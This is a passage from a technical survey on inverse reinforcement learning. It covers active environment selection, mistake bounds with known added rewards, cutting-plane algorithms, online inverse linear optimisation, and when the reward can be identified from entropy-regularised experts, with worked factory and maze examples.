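*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) provides a guarantee for experts who choose actions partly at random. The learner first cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly chooses the environment that would add the most information about aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

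After the initial phase, the upper bound on the learner's loss in the worst available environment falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories. This bound depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the environments can reveal, but not on the number of environments. The corresponding bound for a learner who keeps cycling through all the environments does depend on their number. In a new environment, the learner may have additional loss from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, and more demonstrations in the available environments can't reduce it.

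The benefit of choosing environments depends on how they differ. Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten environments with 20 states each. When all ten revealed the same information, choosing between them made no difference. When they all differed from each other by about the same amount, the two-phase method chose each about equally often, much as cycling through them would. The advantage was largest in sets where some environments were similar and others unusual. After 100 trajectories in these sets, the worst loss over 1,000 new environments was 0.14 with the two-phase method, 0.17 with the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, and 0.20 with cycling. Skipping the initial phase reduced the loss slightly further, to 0.13, but the guarantee does not cover this version.

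In another test with 100 random mazes, the version without an initial phase needed 20 trajectories to match what cycling achieved with 100. That version often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that unsolvable mazes yield no information.

The disagreement comes from what the learner assumes about the expert. If a fully optimal expert cannot reach a goal, every action is equally good and the expert may do anything, so the learner can rule out very little. The expert in Villin and colleagues' model chooses equally good actions equally often. If such an expert moves at random, the learner can infer that all the squares within reach have the same reward.

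For experts of this kind, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to an added constant.

### Can the expert keep up?

All these methods assume that the expert understands each new environment and works out a new policy for it. People do not always do this when they have to discover the changes for themselves. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) tested how people adapt to changes in a virtual environment with ten states. One group of 130 people searched an apartment for hidden cash. They first learned the best route from the starting point, then made nine practice runs that began partway along the routes, where they could discover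 that something had changed. Finally, they chose a route from the starting point again.

The participants often switched to the new best route when the rewards had changed. When the connections between states had changed, they switched no more often than in a control condition where the old route was still best. Musial and colleagues think people most likely rely partly on stored predictions of which states they will reach and do not fully update them. Alternatively, people may plan ahead but learn about the connections more slowly than about rewards.

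An observer who assumed full optimality would treat the old route as the best one under the new connections. The resulting inequality would be false and could exclude the true reward.

Amin and Singh's environments are easier to understand in one respect, because the change affects the next step rather than a distant one. But the expert needs to know the probabilities in stage two very precisely. By the seventh round of binary search, the gamble and the certain option differ by at most 1/128 of the scale. An expert who learned the odds from experience would need about 4,000 trials of a roughly even gamble to estimate its probability with a standard error that small. So the experimenter would have to state the probabilities, and the expert would have to believe them.

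Binary search also can't correct a mistaken answer, because it never returns to an interval it has ruled out. In the run with eight states, G has a reward of 0.6 on the 0–1 scale. If the expert gambled by mistake in experiment 4, the interval for G would become 0 to 0.5. The expert would then correctly stay in every later experiment, and the estimate would approach 0.5 and never reach 0.6. A long run of identical answers can suggest such a mistake, and the experimenter could then repeat the earlier comparison.

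The algorithm also assumes that the reward depends only on the state. Suppose the expert incurs a one-off penalty c for gambling. Staying is then optimal if R(s) + c(1 − γ)/γ ≥ M, so the experimenter overestimates R(s), and the estimate again depends on γ. The overestimate is c/9 when γ = 0.9 and c when γ = ½. If the penalty were the same in every state, all the estimates from stage two would be too high by the same amount, and the experimenter could not detect the error from the expert's choices.

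### Who can change an environment

Changing the environment makes most sense where it is easier than collecting another demonstration. Villin and colleagues give the examples of a robotics laboratory that changes the mass or friction of the objects a robot handles, and a driving simulator that changes the road conditions. In both, a skilled person has to provide each demonstration. But the experimenter can't make arbitrary changes. In Amin and Singh's maze, for instance, no arrangement of walls lets the agent jump from a bottom corner to a top one, so the experimenter can't offer a direct choice between every pair of squares, or a gamble with chosen odds.

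Outside a laboratory or simulator, an observer may have no control over the transition model. An economist who studies car ownership cannot make a car wear out faster to see what its owner does, but may be able to see how people respond to a payment of known size. In later work, Amin and colleagues keep the environment fixed and do the binary search by varying a known reward that they add to the expert's own.

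## Known added rewards and proofs that allow one inequality at a time

In repeated inverse reinforcement learning, a person maximises θ + R_t, the sum of a fixed private reward and the known reward of task t. A learner that can choose the added rewards can measure θ in a few tasks. It can need many more when an adversary chooses the tasks, because each demonstration may then reveal only one inequality.

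### Measuring rewards with payments

In the first construction of Amin and colleagues, the transition model never changes. One state is the reference state, which the person can never leave and whose reward is zero. In every other state, one action keeps the person there and the other moves them to the reference state.

Let y = θ(s) + R_t(s) be the total reward in state s. An agent that stays forever collects y on every step, while one that leaves collects y once and then nothing. The discounted return from staying minus that from leaving is γy/(1 − γ), so staying is optimal exactly when y ≥ 0 and leaving exactly when y ≤ 0. The choice therefore shows only whether θ(s) is above or below −R_t(s).

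For example, let town B be the reference state, and suppose that a person's private reward for living in town A, θ(A), is 0.3 per day. The learner knows only that θ(A) lies between −1 and 1. In each task, the learner sets a payment for living in A (or a charge, if negative) so that the private reward and the payment would add up to zero if θ(A) were at the midpoint of the remaining interval.

| Task | Payment in A | Total reward in A | Choice | Remaining interval for θ(A) |
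|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | stays | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | leaves | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.05 | stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | −0.075 | leaves | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 5 | −0.3125 | −0.0125 | leaves | 0.25 to 0.3125 |

After k tasks, the midpoint of the interval is within 2⁻ᵏ of the true reward, so seven tasks are enough for an accuracy of 0.01. As in Amin and Singh's binary search with gambles, the learner can run the search for all states at once, so O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations are enough for any number of states. Their method first has to find the best and worst states to set a scale, but here the added rewards already provide one.

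### Tasks the learner does not choose

Most learners cannot choose their tasks. If the same task keeps arriving with no added reward, the learner will never identify θ, but it does not need to, because it can copy the first demonstration. Amin and colleagues therefore count mistakes. In each round, a task arrives and the learner proposes a policy. If the policy's loss relative to the best policy is at most ε, the person accepts it and demonstrates nothing. If the loss is larger, the learner has made a mistake and the person demonstrates the best policy. They aim to limit the total number of mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks.

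*Learning from Rational Behavior* (Jabbari, Rogers and colleagues, 2015) had already bounded the number of mistakes a learner makes in a similar problem. The learner predicts the solutions of linear programs, such as a consumer's purchases, with only partial information about the objective.

The learner can reduce each task to a menu of vectors. Each policy's vector x is its occupancy measure (here, the discounted share of time in each state), starting from the second step. The first step does not matter because every policy collects the same reward in the starting state. The policy's average discounted reward is then (θ + R_t)·x, and the person picks the vector that maximizes it. In the Near-or-Far example with γ = 0.9, the menu contains one vector with a share of 1 at Near and another with 0.1 at Detour and 0.9 at Far.

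The number of policies can be exponential in the number of states, but the bounds depend only on d, the dimension of the vectors. Here d is the number of states minus one, because the reference state's reward is fixed. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is the number of features instead.

### One cut for each mistake

The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains every reward it still considers possible, and proposes the policy that is best for the reward at the centre, c. Suppose it proposes x and the person responds with x*. Then

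(θ + R_t)·(x* − x) > ε, because the learner made a mistake, and

(c + R_t)·(x* − x) ≤ 0, because x was the best choice for c.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

(θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε.

The added reward cancels, and θ must lie on one side of a flat boundary through the centre of the ellipsoid. The learner discards the half on the other side and finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half.

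Suppose there are two unknown rewards, θ(A) and θ(C), both between −1 and 1. The first ellipsoid is then a disc centred on (0, 0) with radius √2. Someone in town B has to move permanently to A or C, with no payments. The learner rates A and C equally and proposes C, but the person chooses A, so θ(A) > θ(C). The new ellipse is centred on (⅓, −⅓) and has 77 per cent of the old area. If the same choice comes up again, the learner will propose C only if C pays at least ⅔ more than A.

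A demonstration can contain more information than the learner uses here. The person's policy is at least as good as every available policy, but the algorithm compares it only with the rejected proposal. The derivation doesn't require the person's policy to be optimal, since any policy that beats the proposal by more than ε gives a valid cut.

To bound the number of mistakes, Amin and colleagues compare how fast the ellipsoid shrinks with how small it can get. Each cut multiplies its volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). But no cut removes a reward that is within ε/2 of θ in every coordinate. To see this, suppose a cut removes θ′. Then (θ′ − c)·(x* − x) < 0, so (θ − θ′)·(x* − x) > ε. The entries of x* − x have absolute values that add up to at most 2, so θ and θ′ must differ by more than ε/2 in some coordinate. The volume therefore has a positive lower limit, and the learner makes at most

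2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) = O(d² log(d/ε))

mistakes. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, this is about 1,570.

The bound holds for an endless sequence of tasks, but the mistakes can occur at any point in it. The learner may go a million tasks without a mistake and then meet a task that depends on a part of θ it has never needed. Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could cause another mistake, c is within ε of θ in every coordinate. A learner that does not choose the tasks cannot ensure that it reaches that point.

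### An adversary who asks about one coordinate at a time

To find out how many mistakes are unavoidable, Amin and colleagues design tasks that are as uninformative as possible. Each menu has only two vectors, the zero vector, which represents staying in the reference state forever, and a vector that represents spending all the time in a single state j. The person prefers state j if θ(j) + R_t(j) is positive and the reference state if the sum is negative.

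The proof draws each θ(j) uniformly at random between −1 and 1. In the first phase, the added reward is zero and the adversary asks about each of the d coordinates in turn. The learner has no information about the sign of θ(j), so it is wrong half the time whatever algorithm it uses. In the second phase, the adversary adds −½ to the reward of each state whose private reward turned out positive and ½ to the others. This puts the threshold at the middle of each remaining interval, so the learner has to guess again.

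Each phase causes about d/2 mistakes and halves every interval. The phases can continue until the intervals shrink to about ε, when a wrong answer loses too little value to count as a mistake. This takes about log₂(1/ε) phases, so the expected number of mistakes is Ω(d log(1/ε)). At least one fixed θ must produce at least the average number of mistakes, so the bound also holds in the worst case.

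The added rewards do not reveal θ, even though the adversary knows it, because the adversary uses them only to centre the interval that the learner could already work out.

The tolerance ε complicates the count slightly. After a counted mistake, the learner knows that the total reward is more than ε away from zero, so the interval shrinks to a little less than half its length. If the person accepts the proposal, the learner knows that its answer was right to within ε. Allowing for ε, the proof gives at least d/4 mistakes in each of about log₂(2/(5ε)) phases. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is five phases and 12.5 expected mistakes, far below the upper bound of 1,570.

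### Turning a menu into a decision process

A lower bound for menus of arbitrary vectors would not automatically apply to Markov decision processes, because there might be no environment that produces those menus. Amin and colleagues show how to build an environment that does. The person starts in the reference state, and every other state is absorbing. For the adversary's menus, one action stays in the reference state and the other goes straight to state j.

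The same design works for any vector x with nonnegative entries that add up to at most 1. If m is their sum, the action should lead to each state j with probability

(1 − γ)x(j) / (1 − γm)

and otherwise leave the person in the reference state, to try again on the next step. For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the action should give a share of ½ to town A and ½ to the reference state. The formula gives a probability of 1/11 of moving to A on each step. The average delay before the move accounts for the time in the reference state.

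This environment limits what a demonstration can reveal. There are only two actions, so the person rejects only one alternative. If a third action led to state k, someone who stayed in the reference state would show that j and k each had a total reward of at most zero. State j is also absorbing, so the person makes no further choices there. If j were not absorbing, the demonstration could include a second comparison, and the value of going to j would depend on rewards elsewhere.

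The reference state gives one side of the comparison a known value. If both options had unknown rewards, a choice would only relate one unknown to the other, and the adversary could not halve the interval for a single coordinate.

The payment construction also has two actions and a reference state, but each demonstration there gives d yes-or-no answers, because the person may start in any of the d other states and each is compared with the reference state. In the adversary's tasks, the person starts in the reference state and makes one choice, so each demonstration gives one answer. Measuring d rewards to within ε takes about d log₂(1/ε) answers in both cases. A learner who designs the tasks can get d answers from each demonstration. An adversary has no reason to allow this, because the learner would then get all d answers from one mistake.

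### Payments in a fixed environment

Between these extremes, a learner may be able to set the payments but not the environment or the starting state. In the Near-or-Far example, the person's choice without payments shows only that

R(Near) − 0.1 R(Detour) − 0.9 R(Far) ≥ 0.

The learner can find the exact value of the left side by paying the person to take the other route and varying the amount. With rewards of 1 in Near, 0 in Detour and 1.1 in Far, that value is 0.01. However, the learner can't use payments to find the three rewards individually, because changing them doesn't affect the person's choice if the left side stays the same.

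To identify the whole reward, the vectors on the menu have to vary in every direction. Amin and colleagues measure this by what they call the spread. They put the K vectors into a matrix as columns, subtract the average column from each, and take the d-th largest singular value, which measures the variation in the direction where the vectors vary least. With fewer than d + 1 different vectors, the spread is always zero. If it is positive, O(d² log(d/ε)) tasks can reduce the error in each coordinate to at most

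ε √((K − 1)/2) / spread.

Suppose someone in B can stay, move to A or move to C. The spread is about 0.58, and the maximum error is 1.7ε. If the third option is instead to divide the time between A and C, with 90 per cent in A, learning about C is much harder. The spread falls to 0.07, and the maximum error rises to 13.5ε.

The proof sets the added reward to −c, the negative of the learner's estimate. All policies then look equally good to the learner, but the person's total reward is θ − c, which is the learner's error. If the error is large enough, some policy falls more than ε short of the best one, and proposing it prompts a demonstration. The learner does not know which policy that is and could propose a good one by luck, so the theorem guarantees only that some way of breaking the ties leads to the required demonstrations.

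### When the person shows only a trajectory

A real person would probably demonstrate one trajectory rather than a list of discounted shares. They would also see only one trajectory from the learner, which might turn out well or badly by chance. Amin and colleagues therefore have the person check each of the learner's actions and object if its value is more than ε below the best available.

The person then demonstrates from the state where the learner went wrong. If they started from the beginning instead, they might never reach that state, and the trajectory could be irrelevant to the mistake.

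A single trajectory gives only a noisy estimate of the shares, so the learner averages the demonstrations from a batch of mistakes before making a cut. Each demonstration can stop after a fixed number of steps, such as 48 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, because later rewards have little weight. The bound on mistakes becomes d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

However, the theorem's batch size is too small. For d = 10, ε = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, its formula gives 34 mistakes per batch, but the inequality used in the proof requires about 300,000. Using the larger batch size does not change how the bound grows with d and ε, but it makes the guarantee much less useful in practice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) also combines batches with ellipsoid cuts, for rewards that depend on a context.

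### Closing the gap between the bounds

The upper bound for full demonstrations, d² log(d/ε), is at least d times the lower bound, d log(1/ε). Most of the difference comes from redrawing the ellipsoid after each cut, which puts back much of the volume that the cut removed. With d = 10, the guaranteed reduction in volume is about 4 per cent per mistake.

Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, use a theorem by Grünbaum that allows larger reductions. Any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex shape leaves at least 1/e of the volume, or 37 per cent, on each side. Suppose the learner keeps the exact shape that remains after each cut and uses its centre of gravity as c. The inequalities in Amin and colleagues' proof hold for any c, so the rest of their argument still applies. The number of mistakes is then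 at most about

2.2 d ln(4/ε),

or 130 for d = 10 and ε = 0.01. This matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, under the same feedback. The disadvantage is that the shape gains a face with every mistake, and its centre of gravity is harder to compute than the centre of an ellipsoid. The learner can approximate it by random sampling, and a version of Grünbaum's theorem covers cuts that pass close to the centre.

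### Feedback in every round

Gollapudi and colleagues designed their algorithms for a different problem, contextual recommendation, which other researchers study as online inverse linear optimisation. For example, a navigation service recommends a route, then observes which route the user considers best. The goal is to keep the service's total loss over T rounds small. Known added rewards fit into this problem as one more feature, with a known weight of 1.

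The service sees the best option in every round but never finds out how much its own recommendation lost. In Amin and colleagues' protocol for repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the learner instead finds out whether its loss exceeded ε and sees a demonstration only if it did. Because that learner ignores small mistakes, its cuts never come too close to θ. The service cannot tell which mistakes are small, so Gollapudi and colleagues expand the set of possible weights by 1/T in all directions and use the centre of gravity of the expanded set, which gives a total loss of O(d log T).

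Total loss can stay finite even though the number of mistakes grows as ε shrinks. In the adversary's tasks from the lower bound, every phase causes about the same number of wrong answers, but each wrong answer adds half as much loss as in the phase before. The expected loss is d/4 in the first phase and d/8 in the second, and the expected total never exceeds d/2. But if the person demonstrated only after losses above ε, the adversary could keep repeating a task on which the learner lost slightly less than ε, and the total would grow without bound.

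*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) also achieves O(d log T), with a method whose computation per round does not increase with T. Its lower bound, proportional to d, again relies on one question at a time. In each of the first d rounds, the options differ only in one coordinate that the learner has not seen before. Previous choices give no information about this coordinate, so the learner has to guess. The paper leaves open whether a similar bound holds if the options in every round vary in all directions, since a single choice could then provide information about several coordinates.

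*Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) removed the dependence on T with a voting method. In a version with a single tolerance, the learner lays a fine grid over the possible rewards. Each grid point votes for every option that is nearly optimal under its reward, and the learner recommends the option with the largest weighted vote. After seeing the best option, the learner deletes the points that did not vote for it and doubles the weight of the remaining points that did not vote for the recommendation.

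The total weight never increases, because the recommendation had at least as many votes as the best option. But the weight of the grid point closest to θ doubles whenever the learner loses more than ε. If the grid has N points of equal initial weight, this can happen at most log₂ N times. For the rewards and vectors of Amin and colleagues, N is about (4/ε)^d, so the limit is d log₂(4/ε), or 86 mistakes for d = 10 and ε = 0.01. The argument also works if the person demonstrates only after a mistake, since the learner can leave the weights unchanged in other rounds. The drawback is the size of the grid, which has 400¹⁰ points in this example.

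Dewasurendra combines grids of many different tolerances into one vote and obtains a total loss of O(d). *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) achieves a loss of the same order with about d² arithmetic operations per round, plus one search for the best option under the current estimate. An AI system, given only an initial prompt, found the paper's main result. The guarantee also holds if the expert's choice is merely at least as good as the learner's, and then it limits the loss relative to the expert's choice.

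Weak feedback can lead to much larger losses when loss is measured against the best option. Gollapudi and colleagues consider a service that suggests two routes to a user, who may then take any route at least as good as both. If the number of possible routes is exponential in d, every algorithm can suffer a total loss that is either exponential in d or proportional to T.

*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) proves that when the expert always reveals the best option, and the reward vector and the options have length at most 1, the smallest achievable expected loss is proportional to √d. The proved bound is 2²¹√d, which is lower than that of Cai and colleagues only when d exceeds about ten billion. If each coordinate of the reward can be as large as 1, as Amin and colleagues assume, losses can be √d times larger, and the total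 is proportional to d. Whether an algorithm can achieve the √d rate in polynomial time is still open.

None of these bounds limits the number of mistakes if every loss, however small, counts as a mistake, because an adversary can keep halving an interval forever. But if the options are lists of whole numbers within a fixed range, there are only finitely many different comparisons to ask about. For such options, *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) proves that a learner can keep its total number of mistakes finite, provided that the best option is always unique.

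## Experts who choose at random: from inequalities to equations

An optimal expert's choice between two routes shows which one is better, but not by how much. In the last section, the learner measured the difference by varying a payment until the expert switched routes. If the expert chooses partly at random, and the learner knows how the probability of taking each route depends on the routes' values, the learner can infer the difference without payments from how often the expert takes each route.

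### From frequencies to values

The most common model is the entropy-regularised expert. The entropy of a choice with probabilities p(a) is −Σ p(a) log p(a), where log is the natural logarithm. It is zero if the expert always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. On each step, the expert receives the usual reward plus λ times the entropy of the current choice, where λ > 0 sets the weight of entropy relative to reward.

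Let V(s) be the highest value the expert can achieve from state s, including future bonuses, and let Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γP_{s,a}V. In state s, the expert picks the probabilities that maximise

Σ p(a) Q(s,a) − λ Σ p(a) log p(a).

To solve this, let W = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) and q(a) = exp((Q(s,a) − W)/λ). The numbers q(a) are positive and add up to 1, so they are probabilities. Substituting Q(s,a) = W + λ log q(a) turns the expression into

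W − λ Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)).

The remaining sum is the relative entropy of p and q, which is zero if p = q and positive otherwise. The best choice is therefore p = q, and the maximum is W, so W = V(s). This gives

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ.

Subtracting this equation for action b from the same equation for action a removes V(s):

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

In the Near-or-Far example, suppose that λ = 1 and the expert goes to Near with probability 0.73. The log-odds are log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. In the other three states, both actions have the same effect, so the expert takes each half the time and collects the same bonus on either route. These bonuses cancel, which leaves

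0.9 (10 R(Near) − R(Detour) − 9 R(Far)) ≈ 1.

An optimal expert who went to Near would have shown only that the left side is at least 0, which defines a half-space. The frequency narrows this half-space to a single hyperplane parallel to its boundary.

### One reward for every value function

The equations still don't determine the whole reward. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy π that takes every action with positive probability, and any list of numbers v with one entry per state, exactly one reward makes π the expert's policy and v its value function:

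r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γP_{s,a}v.

No other reward is possible, because this is the equation for log π(a|s) solved for r(s,a). To check that this reward works, we put v into the formula for the optimal value:

λ log Σ exp((r(s,a) + γP_{s,a}v)/λ) = λ log Σ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ) = v(s).

So v solves the entropy-regularised version of the Bellman equation. Kang shows that this equation has only one solution, for the same reason that the ordinary Bellman equation does. Therefore v is the optimal value function, and the equation for log π(a|s) gives back the policy π.

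The formula is the value-and-gap form from the section on the inequalities, with −λ log π(a|s) in place of the gap. The observer can calculate this term from the action frequencies, whereas the gap of a rejected action could be any nonnegative number.

Under the original rewards, with γ = ½ and λ = 1, a factory owner runs the machine on 12.5 per cent of the days when it is worn and repairs it on about 0.03 per cent of the days when it is good. The table shows three rewards that lead to exactly these frequencies.

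| | True reward | Both values set to 0 | Values set to 0 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a good machine | 10 | −0.0003 | −5.00 |
| Repair a good machine | 0 | −8.03 | −8.03 |
| Run a worn machine | 2 | −2.08 | 7.92 |
| Repair a worn machine | 0 | −0.13 | 19.87 |
| V(good) | 16.05 | 0 | 0 |
| V(worn) | 8.16 | 0 | 20 |

With both values set to 0, the reward is λ log π(a|s), and the owner has no reason to think about the future. Cao and colleagues point out that many algorithms tacitly assume such a short-sighted expert.

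A state-action reward has |S||A| unknowns. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides |S|(|A| − 1) independent equations, which leaves |S| unknowns free. In the factory, there are four unknowns and two equations, so the possible rewards form a two-dimensional set. If the owner always took the same action in each state, the inequalities would leave a four-dimensional set, because they exclude part of the space without reducing its dimension.

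The rewards that remain possible differ only by potential shaping. One of the |S| free numbers is harmless because it only adds the same constant to every reward.

A constant reward no longer explains every behaviour, because it now implies that the expert takes all actions equally often. The scale of the reward is also fixed, but only because the observer knows λ. Doubling λ, the rewards and the values together leaves the policy unchanged, so an observer who did not know λ could not determine the scale.

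*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves similar results for continuous states and actions, such as positions and forces, in problems with a fixed number of steps. In continuous spaces, the observer also can't detect changes to the reward on a set of state-action pairs that the expert reaches with probability zero.

### The precedent in economics

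Economists had reached the same conclusion two decades earlier. In their standard model of dynamic discrete choice, the agent acts optimally, but each action's payoff includes a shock that the observer cannot see. The shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. The agent takes the action with the highest sum of Q(s,a) and shock. If the shocks have unit scale, it chooses action a with probability exp(Q(s,a)) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all actions, which is the entropy-regularised policy with λ = 1. Kang shows that the two models also have the same Bellman equation when the shocks have mean zero, so an observer who sees only states and actions cannot tell them apart.

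Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that, in this model, the choice probabilities determine payoffs only up to a potential. They resolve this by assuming that the observer already knows the payoff of one action in each state, the anchor action. In Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, because the cost of a new engine is part of the model's specification.

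In the factory, the anchor can be repairing the machine, with a known reward of 0. Repairing always leads to a good machine, so the equations for the two repairs are

V(good) = ½ V(good) − log π(repair|good) = ½ V(good) + 8.027

V(worn) = ½ V(good) − log π(repair|worn) = ½ V(good) + 0.133.

The solution is V(good) = 16.05 and V(worn) = 8.16. The reward formula then gives 10 for running a good machine and 2 for running a worn one, so with the anchor, one owner's behaviour is enough to recover these rewards.

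Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because every such behaviour is consistent with some reward that has the assumed anchor payoffs. But if repairs actually cost something, the inferred reward will be a shaped version of the true one.

### A second expert

Without an anchor, the observer can use a second expert who has the same reward but a different discount factor or transition model. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

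w(s) − γP_{s,a}w = w̃(s) − γ̃P̃_{s,a}w̃ for every state s and action a

holds only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. The symbols with a tilde belong to the second environment.

If two entropy-regularised experts act in value-distinguishing environments, and some reward fits both, then their policies determine the reward up to a constant. To prove this, suppose that two rewards fit both experts. Each expert's policy is the same under both rewards, so the λ log π terms cancel when we subtract one reward from the other. This leaves a difference of w − γP_{s,a}w in the first environment and w̃ − γ̃P̃_{s,a}w̃ in the second, where w and w̃ are the differences in the experts' values. These expressions are equal, and the environments are value-distinguishing, so w or w̃ is constant. The difference between the rewards is then constant too.

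Suppose that a second factory owner has the same rewards and λ = 1, but is more patient, with γ = 0.9.

| | γ = ½ | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Worn machine: chance of running it | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| Good machine: chance of repairing it | 0.03% | 0.10% |
| Log-odds of repairing a worn machine | 1.947 | 4.198 |
| Log-odds of running a good machine | 8.027 | 6.901 |
| log π(repair\|worn) − log π(repair\|good) | 7.894 | 6.887 |

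Let x be the unknown amount by which the reward for repairing a good machine exceeds the reward for repairing a worn one. Both repairs lead to a good machine, so V(good) − V(worn) is x plus the number in the last row. The log-odds of repairing a worn machine are the difference between the rewards for repairing and running it, plus γ[V(good) − V(worn)]. The difference in rewards is the same for both owners, so subtracting the first owner's log-odds from the second's gives

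0.9(x + 6.887) − 0.5(x + 7.894) = 4.198 − 1.947.

This simplifies to 0.4x + 2.251 = 2.251, so x = 0 and the two repairs have equal rewards. The observer can then calculate that running a worn machine earns 2 more than repairing it, and that running a good one earns 10 more. Only the overall constant remains unknown. If the observer had watched only one of the owners, x could be any number.

The Near-or-Far example passes this test only in part. Let the rewards be 1 in Near, 0 in Detour and 1.1 in Far, and let λ = 1. An expert with γ = 0.9 goes to Near with probability 0.522, and one with γ = ½ does so with probability 0.611. If the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state, these frequencies give

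10 R(Near) − R(Detour) − 9 R(Far) = 0.1

2 R(Near) − R(Detour) − R(Far) = 0.9.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 8[R(Near) − R(Far)] = −0.8, so Far's reward is 0.1 higher than Near's. The observer can infer this even though both experts choose Near more than half the time. By contrast, no optimal demonstration in this environment could show which of the two rewards is higher.

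But the environments are not value-distinguishing, because R(Start) could still have any value. If setting out for Detour might also carry a penalty, the two equations would have three unknowns, and the observer could no longer compare Near with Far.

Some rewards cannot be recovered from any number of experts. Suppose the factory's income depends on the season. Adding 5 to the reward for every summer day would not change any owner's choices, because no owner can bring about more summer days. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that this happens whenever part of the state evolves independently of the actions and of the rest of the state. Economic models often include such variables, for example the weather or the stock market.

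### Checking the condition

The definition of value-distinguishing environments is hard to check directly, so the same paper replaces it with an equivalent condition on the rank of a matrix. The matrix has one block of rows for each action a, made up of I − γ₁P¹_a and I − γ₂P²_a side by side, where 1 and 2 label the environments. The experts' policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. The rank cannot be 2|S|, because constant value functions never affect behaviour.

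If the experts differ only in their discount factors, it is enough to stack the matrices P_a − P_b for one fixed action a and every other action b, and check that the stacked matrix has rank |S| − 1. In the factory, the difference in transition probabilities between running and repairing is (−½, ½) in the good state and (−1, 1) in the worn state. These rows are multiples of each other, so the rank is 1, the rank required for two states. In the Near-or-Far example, only the row for Start is nonzero, so the rank is again 1, but four states require a rank of 3.

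Cao and colleagues tested the effect of a second expert in a randomly generated environment with ten states and five actions. With one expert, whose discount factor was 0.95, their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were far from the true reward. With a second expert, whose discount factor was 0.25, the program recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. They supplied the exact policies, so the failure to recover the reward from one expert was not due to a lack of data.

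When the policies are estimated, a matrix of sufficient rank may still not determine the reward accurately. If the two environments are nearly alike, the equations are close to redundant, and a small error in the frequencies can cause a large error in the reward. Cao and colleagues recommend comparing the matrix's largest singular value with its second smallest, since the smallest is always zero because of the constant functions.

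They also return to Kalman's problem of inferring a quadratic objective from a linear controller. In their version, the state and the control are single numbers, and the controller adds random noise to its actions. Two controllers with different discount factors are always enough to determine the quadratic reward up to a constant.

### One expert and a simpler reward

The observer may need only one expert if the reward has a simpler form. For a reward that depends only on the state, the log-odds between two actions measure only the difference in the expected value of the next state. This gives |S|(|A| − 1) equations for the |S| state values, and the equations may have no solution.

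No state reward fits the first factory owner's log-odds. For a good machine, the equation is −¼[V(good) − V(worn)] = 8.03, so a worn machine would have to be worth about 32 more than a good one. For a worn machine, it is ½[V(good) − V(worn)] = 1.95, so a good machine would have to be worth 3.9 more than a worn one. Constant state rewards still fitted the behaviour when the owner was fully optimal, but now the two requirements contradict each other, so the observer can be sure that something in the model is wrong.

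Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. They show that, with deterministic transitions, a state reward that fits is unique up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states. The links matter because the agent chooses by comparing possible next states. In the Near-or-Far example, the only link is between Near and Detour.

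A deadline can also replace the second expert, even when rewards depend on the action. If the reward stays the same and the number of steps is fixed, the expert behaves differently with two steps left than with ten, so one expert provides several policies. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur et al., 2021) studies this case for deterministic transitions. With λ = 1, the probability of each trajectory from a given start is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the observer can calculate the differences between the trajectories' total rewards. The remaining question is whether these differences determine the individual rewards.

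If every move in a house takes the agent from upstairs to downstairs or back, all trajectories of the same length from the same room spend the same number of steps upstairs. The agent's choices then cannot reveal whether it likes being there. If the agent can stay still in even one room, trajectories can differ in how many steps they spend upstairs.

Kim and colleagues turn this idea into a general test. They draw a graph with a node for each state-action pair and an arrow to each pair that can come next. When the agent can get from any node to any other, the reward is identifiable up to a constant for all sufficiently distant deadlines if and only if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. A computer can check this in time proportional to the number of arrows. They advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values in a maze to give the mouse the option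 of staying still.

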